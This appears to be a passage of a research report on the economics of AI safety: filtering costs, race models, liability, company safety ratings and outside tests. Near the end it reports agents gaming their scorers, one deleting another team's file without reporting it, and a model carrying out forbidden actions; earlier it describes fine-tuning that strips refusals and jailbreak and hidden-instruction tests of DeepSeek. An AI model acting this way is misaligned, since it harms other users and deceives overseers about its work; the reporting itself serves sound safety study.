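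In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so lower rental prices do not help them. They benefit from cheaper compute only when their university buys new chips or someone publishes a better open-weight model. A single PaperBench evaluation costs as much as renting four H100s for ten weeks at the lowest marketplace price of July 2026.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It adds that a national pilot programme in the United States supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. University groups can still do valuable safety research on models that others have trained, but they are badly placed to study how pretraining choices affect safety, because they would have to train the models themselves.

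### Filtering the training data

The *Deep Ignorance* study is a good example of such research and of a cheap safeguard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with UK AISI to test whether a model would still learn dangerous biology if its training text contained very little of it. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips the team used to develop its filters.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the program keeps them without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

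The classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the FLOP used for training, but filtering needed about 11% as much chip time as training. Filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or some 25,600 chip-hours at 25% of the chips' top speed. The first stage of filtering runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s probably sat idle for part of the run. At $2 per chip-hour, filtering cost about $5,800 and training cost about $51,000 per model.

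The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the size of the model. At the same rate per token, filtering DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $155,000, or 3% of the pretraining bill. Any company that can pretrain a model can pay for this. A university researcher with four H100s would need a month for filtering at the same rate and almost nine months to train one such model.

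O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, some on filtered data, and then tried to teach those models the biology that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is strong evidence, but only for small models and one kind of knowledge. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots, and the team measured their knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. The result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger. Further training on three hundred million tokens costs only tens of dollars in computing for a model of this size, so any protection against a determined attacker has to come from the difficulty of finding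 good text to train on.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The team also tested a method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material internally. This method helped with the problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

Filtering also doesn't give a model good goals. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A developer that filters its data still has to pay for alignment and control.

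### Safeguards that come with a base model

Teams that start from someone else's model can't filter its pretraining data, but they can choose a model whose developer did. They may also inherit the model's training to refuse harmful requests at no cost. They don't inherit the developer's classifiers, monitoring systems or security staff, because these aren't part of the weights.

Inherited refusals are fragile. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further training can consistently defeat existing methods for making safeguards resist tampering, within several hundred steps or fewer. They quote earlier research finding that such training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A model that refuses harmful requests can therefore still have the harmful ability, and more training can make it usable again.

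Further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Researchers have weakened them with harmless data as well as harmful data, so a team that only wants to teach a model a new language may do the same without noticing. When the SEA-LION project adapted its Llama model to Southeast Asian languages, it used over 600 times as many tokens as the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. After that much training, the original developer's safety results are no longer reliable evidence about the new model, and the team has to test it again. Eight runs of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $36,000, nearly a quarter of the $150,000 it would have cost to rent SEA-LION's chip time.

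## How competition changes the incentive to spend on safety

A developer that can afford safety work may still skip it if the work would let rivals get ahead. In simple models of an AI race, the danger usually grows when more teams join and when the teams are more evenly matched. Cheaper compute brings in more teams and can also make them more evenly matched. Small companies have another reason to take risks, because they can lose only what they own, however much damage they cause. But followers can use the safety research that leaders publish, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid visible failures.

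### The race model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

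A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 4, a team of average skill cannot beat the most skilled possible team even by dropping all of them.

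Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If all are equally cautious, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its caution by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. The cost is that whenever it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which loses it ε/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

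s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, teams are completely safe when two compete, but when five compete they choose a caution of 0.4, out of a maximum of 1, and run a 60% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own skill or everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks:

| Spread of skill (µ) | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
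|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Its own skill | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Its own skill | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | Everyone's skill | 12% | 27% |

A wider spread of skill among teams makes the race safer, because cutting corners on safety is less likely to change the winner. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when the spread is wide and teams know only their own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race tends to be more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill.

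The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is 0.24 for the five teams with a 60% risk, compared with 0.6 if all of them were fully cautious. No team can secure the higher payoff alone, since any one of them would gain by taking less care while the other four stayed careful. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extremely large profits, would lower enmity because the losers would receive something too.

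### What cheaper compute changes in the race

The access effect adds teams to the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may finish first. But very few of those programmes could have paid for a leading model, so the number of teams racing to be first, *n*, is closer to the five leading developers plus a handful of well-funded followers than to 72.

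The effect on the gap in skill between developers is less clear. Growing budgets and secret methods widen the gap, but followers can close some of it through distillation and open-weight models. The best open-weight models have not clearly gained on the leaders since 2023, so there is little sign so far that the gap has narrowed at the top.

Cheaper compute can also make it more rewarding to drop safety work. Specialists' salaries don't fall with the cost of training, so the money a small developer would free up for training becomes larger relative to what it already spends on training. In the model, this has the same effect as a lower µ.

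Followers can also affect how careful the leader is. Benchmarks make skill fairly public, so the case in which everyone knows everyone's skill is probably the most realistic. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses caution *s*. If the leader wins, the second team expects *s* × (1 − *e*). To win instead, it has to reduce its own caution to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. It has no reason to try as long as

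s ≤ Δ ÷ e

A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 can therefore set its caution at 0.6. If the follower halves the lead, the leader's caution drops to 0.3. A small company can make the race more dangerous by getting close to the leader, even if it is careful itself and never wins.

In the race model, development ends when one developer wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and the second-best system can also do harm. The race model is therefore more useful for thinking about leaders under pressure than for predicting how followers behave.

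### Where later models disagree

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues replaced the single decision with many rounds of development. In each round, a team can pay for precautions or skip them and work faster. A team that skips them has a probability *p* of causing a disaster and losing the prize.

Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, carelessness has a probability *p* of making a team lose the prize, and we count only the final prize per round of work. Two careful teams each expect half a prize. Two careless teams each expect half of 1.5 × (1 − *p*), which is more than half a prize if *p* is below 33%. A careless team racing a careful one expects the whole 1.5 × (1 − *p*), which is more than half a prize if *p* is below 67%. Between 33% and 67%, each team gains by being careless when its rival is careful, although both would do better if both were careful.

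Below 33%, even the teams as a group do better without precautions, because the benefits arrive sooner. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such range, because the two models differ in who a disaster hurts. In Han and colleagues' model, it hurts only the team that causes it, which may be true of a failed product but not of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Their result is a reasonable argument against heavy precautions for low-risk systems, but a weak one when a system could harm outsiders.

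Trager, Emery-Xu, Stafford and colleagues raised a different problem, which concerns the tradeoff between safety and performance. When safety becomes cheaper, a developer may use the gain to build a more capable system or take more risks with it. Suppose a new method halves the number of accidents per task, and the developer responds by letting its AI agents do twice as many tasks without supervision. The total number of accidents stays the same. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, cheaper safety always reduces the risk, because a team has no other use for the savings.

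*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view, common among people who favour racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes the other side more likely to race. The added risk could be enough to make racing the worse choice. In an invented example, racing raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 40%, and raises one side's chance of winning if disaster is avoided from 50% to 70%. If disaster is worth nothing and a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own, the expected value is 0.71 without racing and 0.51 with it. This would deter only racers who believe the 40% figure, and people who think their own precautions are good enough may not believe it.

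In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. Participants had no company or reputation to lose, so the result suggests the direction of the competitive pressure on developers but not its strength. The race model also predicts that less skilled teams are less cautious when teams know only their own skill. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team's caution is a third of its skill, so a team with a skill of 1 is half as cautious as a team with a skill of 2.

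### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

In the race models, a team that causes a disaster loses everything it was hoping to win, but under the law a company can lose only what it has. A company that could never pay full compensation therefore has too little reason to prevent accidents, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

Suppose a $2 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected damage (0.5% of $1 billion), so society should want the company to pay for it. But a company with $10 million to lose saves only 0.5% of $10 million:

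| What the company has to lose | What the precaution is worth to it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 |
| $50 million | $250,000 |
| $400 million | $2 million |
| $1 billion or more | $5 million |

The precaution pays for itself only if a company has at least $400 million at stake. Arcee had raised just under $50 million when it trained Trinity Large. A start-up that rents its chips and spends most of its funding on the training run has even less to lose when it releases the model.

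Falling costs make this problem worse. When a dangerous ability costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, the companies that have it usually have a lot to lose. Once it costs $5 million, companies with almost no assets can build it too.

The argument applies much less to second-tier companies. Z.ai's market value was about $65 billion in July 2026, so a $1 billion accident could in principle cost it the full amount, which gives it a reason to buy the precaution. If it doesn't, there must be another reason, perhaps that it doubts a court would ever make it pay. For an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, the same reduction in risk would be worth $5 billion to society but only $325 million to Z.ai. Few if any developers could pay in full for damage that large, so limited liability weakens the leaders' incentives as well.

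### Safety research as a public good

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Suppose a method for detecting deception costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses. Together they would save $20 million, but none of them would spend $10 million to save itself $4 million. With 20 developers the total savings would rise to $80 million, but each would still save only $4 million and have no reason to fund the work alone.

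A leader may be the exception. If it has enough users for the method to save it $15 million, it will develop the method anyway, and everyone else can use it once it is published. Anthropic has relied on this idea since its founding, according to its chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that other companies could adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it had published them, which would lower the risk from the whole industry's models. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders usually meet a new danger first and can warn the developers who will reach it later.

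A follower that can use a leader's published safety research may do less of its own and still be safer than it would have been alone. Suppose the follower would have spent $3 million on safety research if nobody else did any. A leader then publishes results that would have cost the follower $5 million to obtain, and the follower cuts its own spending to $1 million. It now benefits from $6 million of research instead of $3 million. A follower's low spending is therefore not by itself evidence that its model is dangerous.

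A follower can get only knowledge this way. Someone still has to monitor the company's agents, guard its weights, and apply the published method to each new model. If Trager and colleagues are right, the follower may also take the free research as a reason to move faster.

Competition also gives leaders a reason to publish less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to debate the risks in public. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published review to avoid helping rivals. The same evidence often bears on both safety and training, so followers can miss safety findings even when a leader would like to share them.

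### Customers, reputation and founders

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be found out, in which case customers abandon its product and it earns nothing that round.

In a hypothetical market worth $10 million a round, where precautions cost each team $1 million and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, two careful teams earn $4 million each. If one becomes careless, it takes 60% of the market, or $6 million, and spends nothing on precautions. It gains from this unless the chance of being found out is above one in three.

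Concern for reputation probably gives developers enough reason to make their products reliable, but much less reason to do safety work that protects people other than their customers. A bank soon notices if an AI agent deletes its records or invents figures. Customers have less reason to check whether a model would help a stranger design a weapon, because they don't suffer the harm themselves. If the attacker used an open-weight model, investigators may not be able to establish which one.

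Employees can add to the pressure. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a "race to the top". This is his account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because experienced engineers are so scarce. The effect should be strongest among leading companies, since they compete for the same people. A small company that struggles to hire anyone has less room to select people by their reasons for joining.

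Some founders care about harm to others. In the example of the $2 million precaution, the founder of the $10 million company would pay for it if they gave harm to outsiders about 39% as much weight as the company's own losses. That level of concern is not unusual, but investors may not share it, and a founder who spends more on safety than rivals may run out of money sooner.

Races also weaken once an ability is common. A company gains little by being the hundredth to offer a chatbot as good as last year's, and a start-up that adapts an open-weight model to sort invoices isn't racing towards powerful AI at all. But companies that sell a common ability compete on price, so they may be tempted to skimp on safety to save money rather than time. If a company spends 44 cents to produce a million tokens and filters add 20%, its cost rises to about 53 cents, and customers who care only about price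 will go to a cheaper seller without filters.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's safety policy is a real-world test of how a leading developer responds to competition. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described the pledge as core to the company's safety effort.

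In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

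The company now makes three promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
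| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a careless rival close behind, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. This is much like the race model, where a leader's caution depends on its lead. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of developers grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is 81% with two rivals and 35% with ten. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

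Competition was not the only reason for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed tests that could not settle whether a model had become dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and protections that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen. A company that wants to keep its lead also has an interest in blaming its rivals. The case fits the theory but doesn't show how much of the change competition caused.

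Other parts of the same history do not fit a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, although no rival had to do the same, and says their cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first. Leading developers seem willing to pay for safeguards but much less willing to promise a delay. If smaller developers respond in the same way, they are more likely to copy a published filter than to hold back a finished model for months of testing.

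### Followers and the pacing debate

By the summer of 2026, some people at the leading companies wanted everyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, the only one that does not require slowing down. According to a comment quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating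 the wider deliberation it considers missing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a version in which each company acts separately. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit based on loss alone and still make its models more capable. Such limits also wouldn't slow a company that was behind until it reached them.

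Competition from followers is a serious problem for any plan that covers only the leading developers. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models become critically capable. If the leaders delay a dangerous ability by a year but a follower six months behind them doesn't slow down, the follower gets there six months after the leaders would have, so the world gains six months instead of twelve. With a lag of four to eight months, the leaders can't gain a full year unless the followers slow down too.

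If the leading developers slowed down, some of their followers would slow down too without meaning to, because they learn from the leaders' models and methods. In a July position on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If its argument is right, followers would close much of the gap and then progress more slowly, since they would have nobody left to copy. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of their progress comes from their own work, which nobody has measured.

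Critics suspect the motives of leading AI companies that call for a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for one. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up.

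The effect of a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, they lose part of their advantage to followers. If followers have to obey the same limits on progress, or lose access to chips and to the leaders' models, the current ranking becomes much harder to change. A plan that holds everyone back is more likely to give safety research more time, but it also gives the most protection to the companies already in front.

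## What smaller developers have done on safety so far

Most smaller AI companies publish much less safety work than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several models from smaller companies have done badly in independent tests. Size explains only part of the difference, since Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are also leading developers and received poor safety ratings in 2026. In a December test of AI agents, a Google model cheated more often than any other. The safety ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and they leave out nearly all start-ups, non-profits and universities.

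### Safety grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The last column counts technical safety papers from 2023 to May 2026:

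| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

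The five leading developers average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of that gap. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only slightly more than the 0.88 average for Z.ai and Alibaba.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, and the panel found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The company did not lack compute, since it agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic. The likeliest explanation is that its managers had other priorities. Meta went the other way, from sixth place to fourth, after it published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more widely.

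Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, so a small budget is unlikely to explain its low score. Mistral, a French company with far less money, came last. Mistral's panel grades may reflect attitude as much as resources, because the reviewers noted that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

The leaders do not set a high standard either. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

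The index is quite an indirect measure of alignment and control work. Its grades also cover whistleblowing rules, military contracts and lobbying. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, so two experts could give different grades based on the same evidence.

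### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. More than a year after the deadline, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, while all five leading developers did.

In this group of nine, size perfectly predicts who has a framework, but the pattern does not hold in a larger group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in late 2025. These include Cohere, Naver and the coding start-up Magic, which are all much smaller than Alibaba.

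A framework is also some of the cheapest safety work a company can do. If three specialists at $300,000 a year each spent six months writing one, it would cost $450,000, or 0.2% of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. Following the framework costs much more, and a company that publishes one invites criticism whenever it falls short of it. Reluctance to make that commitment explains why some companies have no framework better than the cost of writing one does.

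Where a company is based may also matter. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge these companies only by the American practice of voluntary disclosure. The reviewers still objected that the companies left extreme risks entirely to the government.

Having a framework guarantees little. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about model releases. At OpenAI, leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

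### Safety work that Z.ai does not publish

The institute found no public plan for how Z.ai monitors the AI systems its own staff use. But the company said in its survey response that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses the logs for abnormal behaviour and monitors outputs live. It also said it has tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and that it has an emergency plan with a named commander and staff on call at all times.

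Z.ai reported a safety team of ten or more technical staff. The team works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The company mentioned no team for longer-term alignment research. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing so fast.

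Z.ai made these claims itself, and the institute could not check them. If they are true, the company does a reasonable amount of control work and gets little credit for it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey, so they may or may not have similar systems.

A company that discloses little safety work may be spending little on it, or it may be spending a fair amount on a team too small to cover everything. Ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost the equivalent of 1.4% of Z.ai's annual spending on R&D compute. Doubling that share would pay for only 20 people to test for dangerous abilities, monitor agents, secure the company's systems and study alignment. A leading developer could employ hundreds of specialists with a smaller share of its compute spending.

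None of the smaller companies in the index publishes what it spends on safety, so the ratings can't show which of them spend too little. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just isn't transparent about them. It did not try to grade how well any company protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on that protection.

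Even if Z.ai's monitoring is good, keeping it secret means other developers can't learn from it and customers can't tell whether it works.

### Safety papers by company

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, September 2024) reviewed 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but did not cover smaller developers. The institute's newer count includes smaller developers, and 114 of its 127 papers (90%) came from those three companies.

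The count includes work on interpretability, oversight, dangerous abilities and other subjects relevant to extreme risks. It leaves out capability research, papers on factual errors and the documents that accompany a model's release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute extended it and added xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies through its own search, so papers from those companies are more likely to be missing.

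Z.ai has no papers on the list, but a company of its size would publish few even if it tried as hard as Anthropic. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and published 20 of the listed papers that year. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, about 5% as much. At Anthropic's rate of papers per dollar, it would have published about one.

xAI does worse on the same comparison. At the end of 2025 it had more than a third as much compute as OpenAI, which published nine of the papers that year. At OpenAI's ratio of papers to compute, xAI would have published about three, but it has none on the list for any year since 2023.

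Comparing companies' safety paper counts with their compute treats compute as a measure of company size, although safety papers depend more on people than on chips. Counting papers also ignores their quality. Google DeepMind's yearly total fell from 13 in 2023 to nine in 2025 while Anthropic's rose from seven to 20, but that alone doesn't show that Google DeepMind became less careful. A company can also write many papers without using the results in its own models.

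### Safety tests of Chinese models

Outside testers can measure a model's behaviour without relying on what its developer discloses. The CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

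The cost of compute can't explain a gap that large. DeepSeek used only about $10,000 of chip time for the instruction and reasoning stage of V3's training. Spending ten times as much on that stage would have added less than 2% to the $5.6 million bill. Good examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals cost more than that chip time, but other developers had published collections of them.

CAISI's results still need careful interpretation because the tests were part of the American government's plan for competing with China in AI, and GPT-5 was newer than R1-0528. The comparison included only one Chinese company, so the results are better evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese or smaller developers in general.

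CAISI's later work on Chinese models has focused on their capabilities. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the leading American models got as far as step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 only to step 11. These scores measure how dangerous a model could be if someone misused it, but not how often it would refuse to help or whether it would attack anything without instructions.

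Chinese researchers run safety tests of their own. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested seven American and Chinese models on text and images. They found that GPT-5.2 did consistently well, while the other models were strong in some tests and weak in others. All seven models came from large companies, so the study is useful for comparing countries but has little bearing on small developers.

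The Shanghai AI Laboratory studies the loss of human control directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines whether agents develop harmful habits as they extend their own memory and tools, and whether they could escape and copy themselves. It also proposes ways to reduce these risks, including a method in which attackers and defenders compete to find better fixes for security flaws. Chinese companies have only four entries on the list of safety papers, all from Alibaba, but much of China's safety research comes from universities and publicly funded laboratories.

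### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan, a small American security company, began publishing its safety tests in early December 2026. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

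Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
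| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and others | 16.6–44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A developer's size does not determine how often its models cheat. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more runs than any open-weight model, including those of Z.ai and Moonshot. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the model's size may have contributed to the cheating.

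A model's age matters a good deal when comparing cheating rates. Anthropic reduced cheating from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5, a drop four times as large as the 2.5-point gap between Opus 5 and the best open-weight model. The best open-weight models are four to eight months behind in ability, so it is fairer to compare them with a leading developer's previous model than with its newest one. The best of them cheats about as often as Opus 5, though the worst cheats far more often.

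The leaders' own low rates seem to be recent. UK AISI used an AI model to check everything OpenAI and Anthropic models did in its hacking tests for cheating. All of the tested models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about some forbidden actions and then carried them out. UK AISI considers these rates minimum estimates because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

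Open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones, but publishing a model's weights does not make it cheat. A lack of money can't explain every case either, since Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world. Perhaps companies that publish weights put less work into this problem because other people will run the model and deal with its failures. The developer's country explains even less, since American companies made the two models that cheated most as well as the seven that cheated least.

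OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates, which is what one would expect if both companies had deliberately trained their agents not to cheat. Google appears to have made progress too, since its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

Small differences between models mean little in this test because it has only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan gives Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Astra and the Claude models may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between either company's newest models and Gemini 3.8 Flash cannot be.

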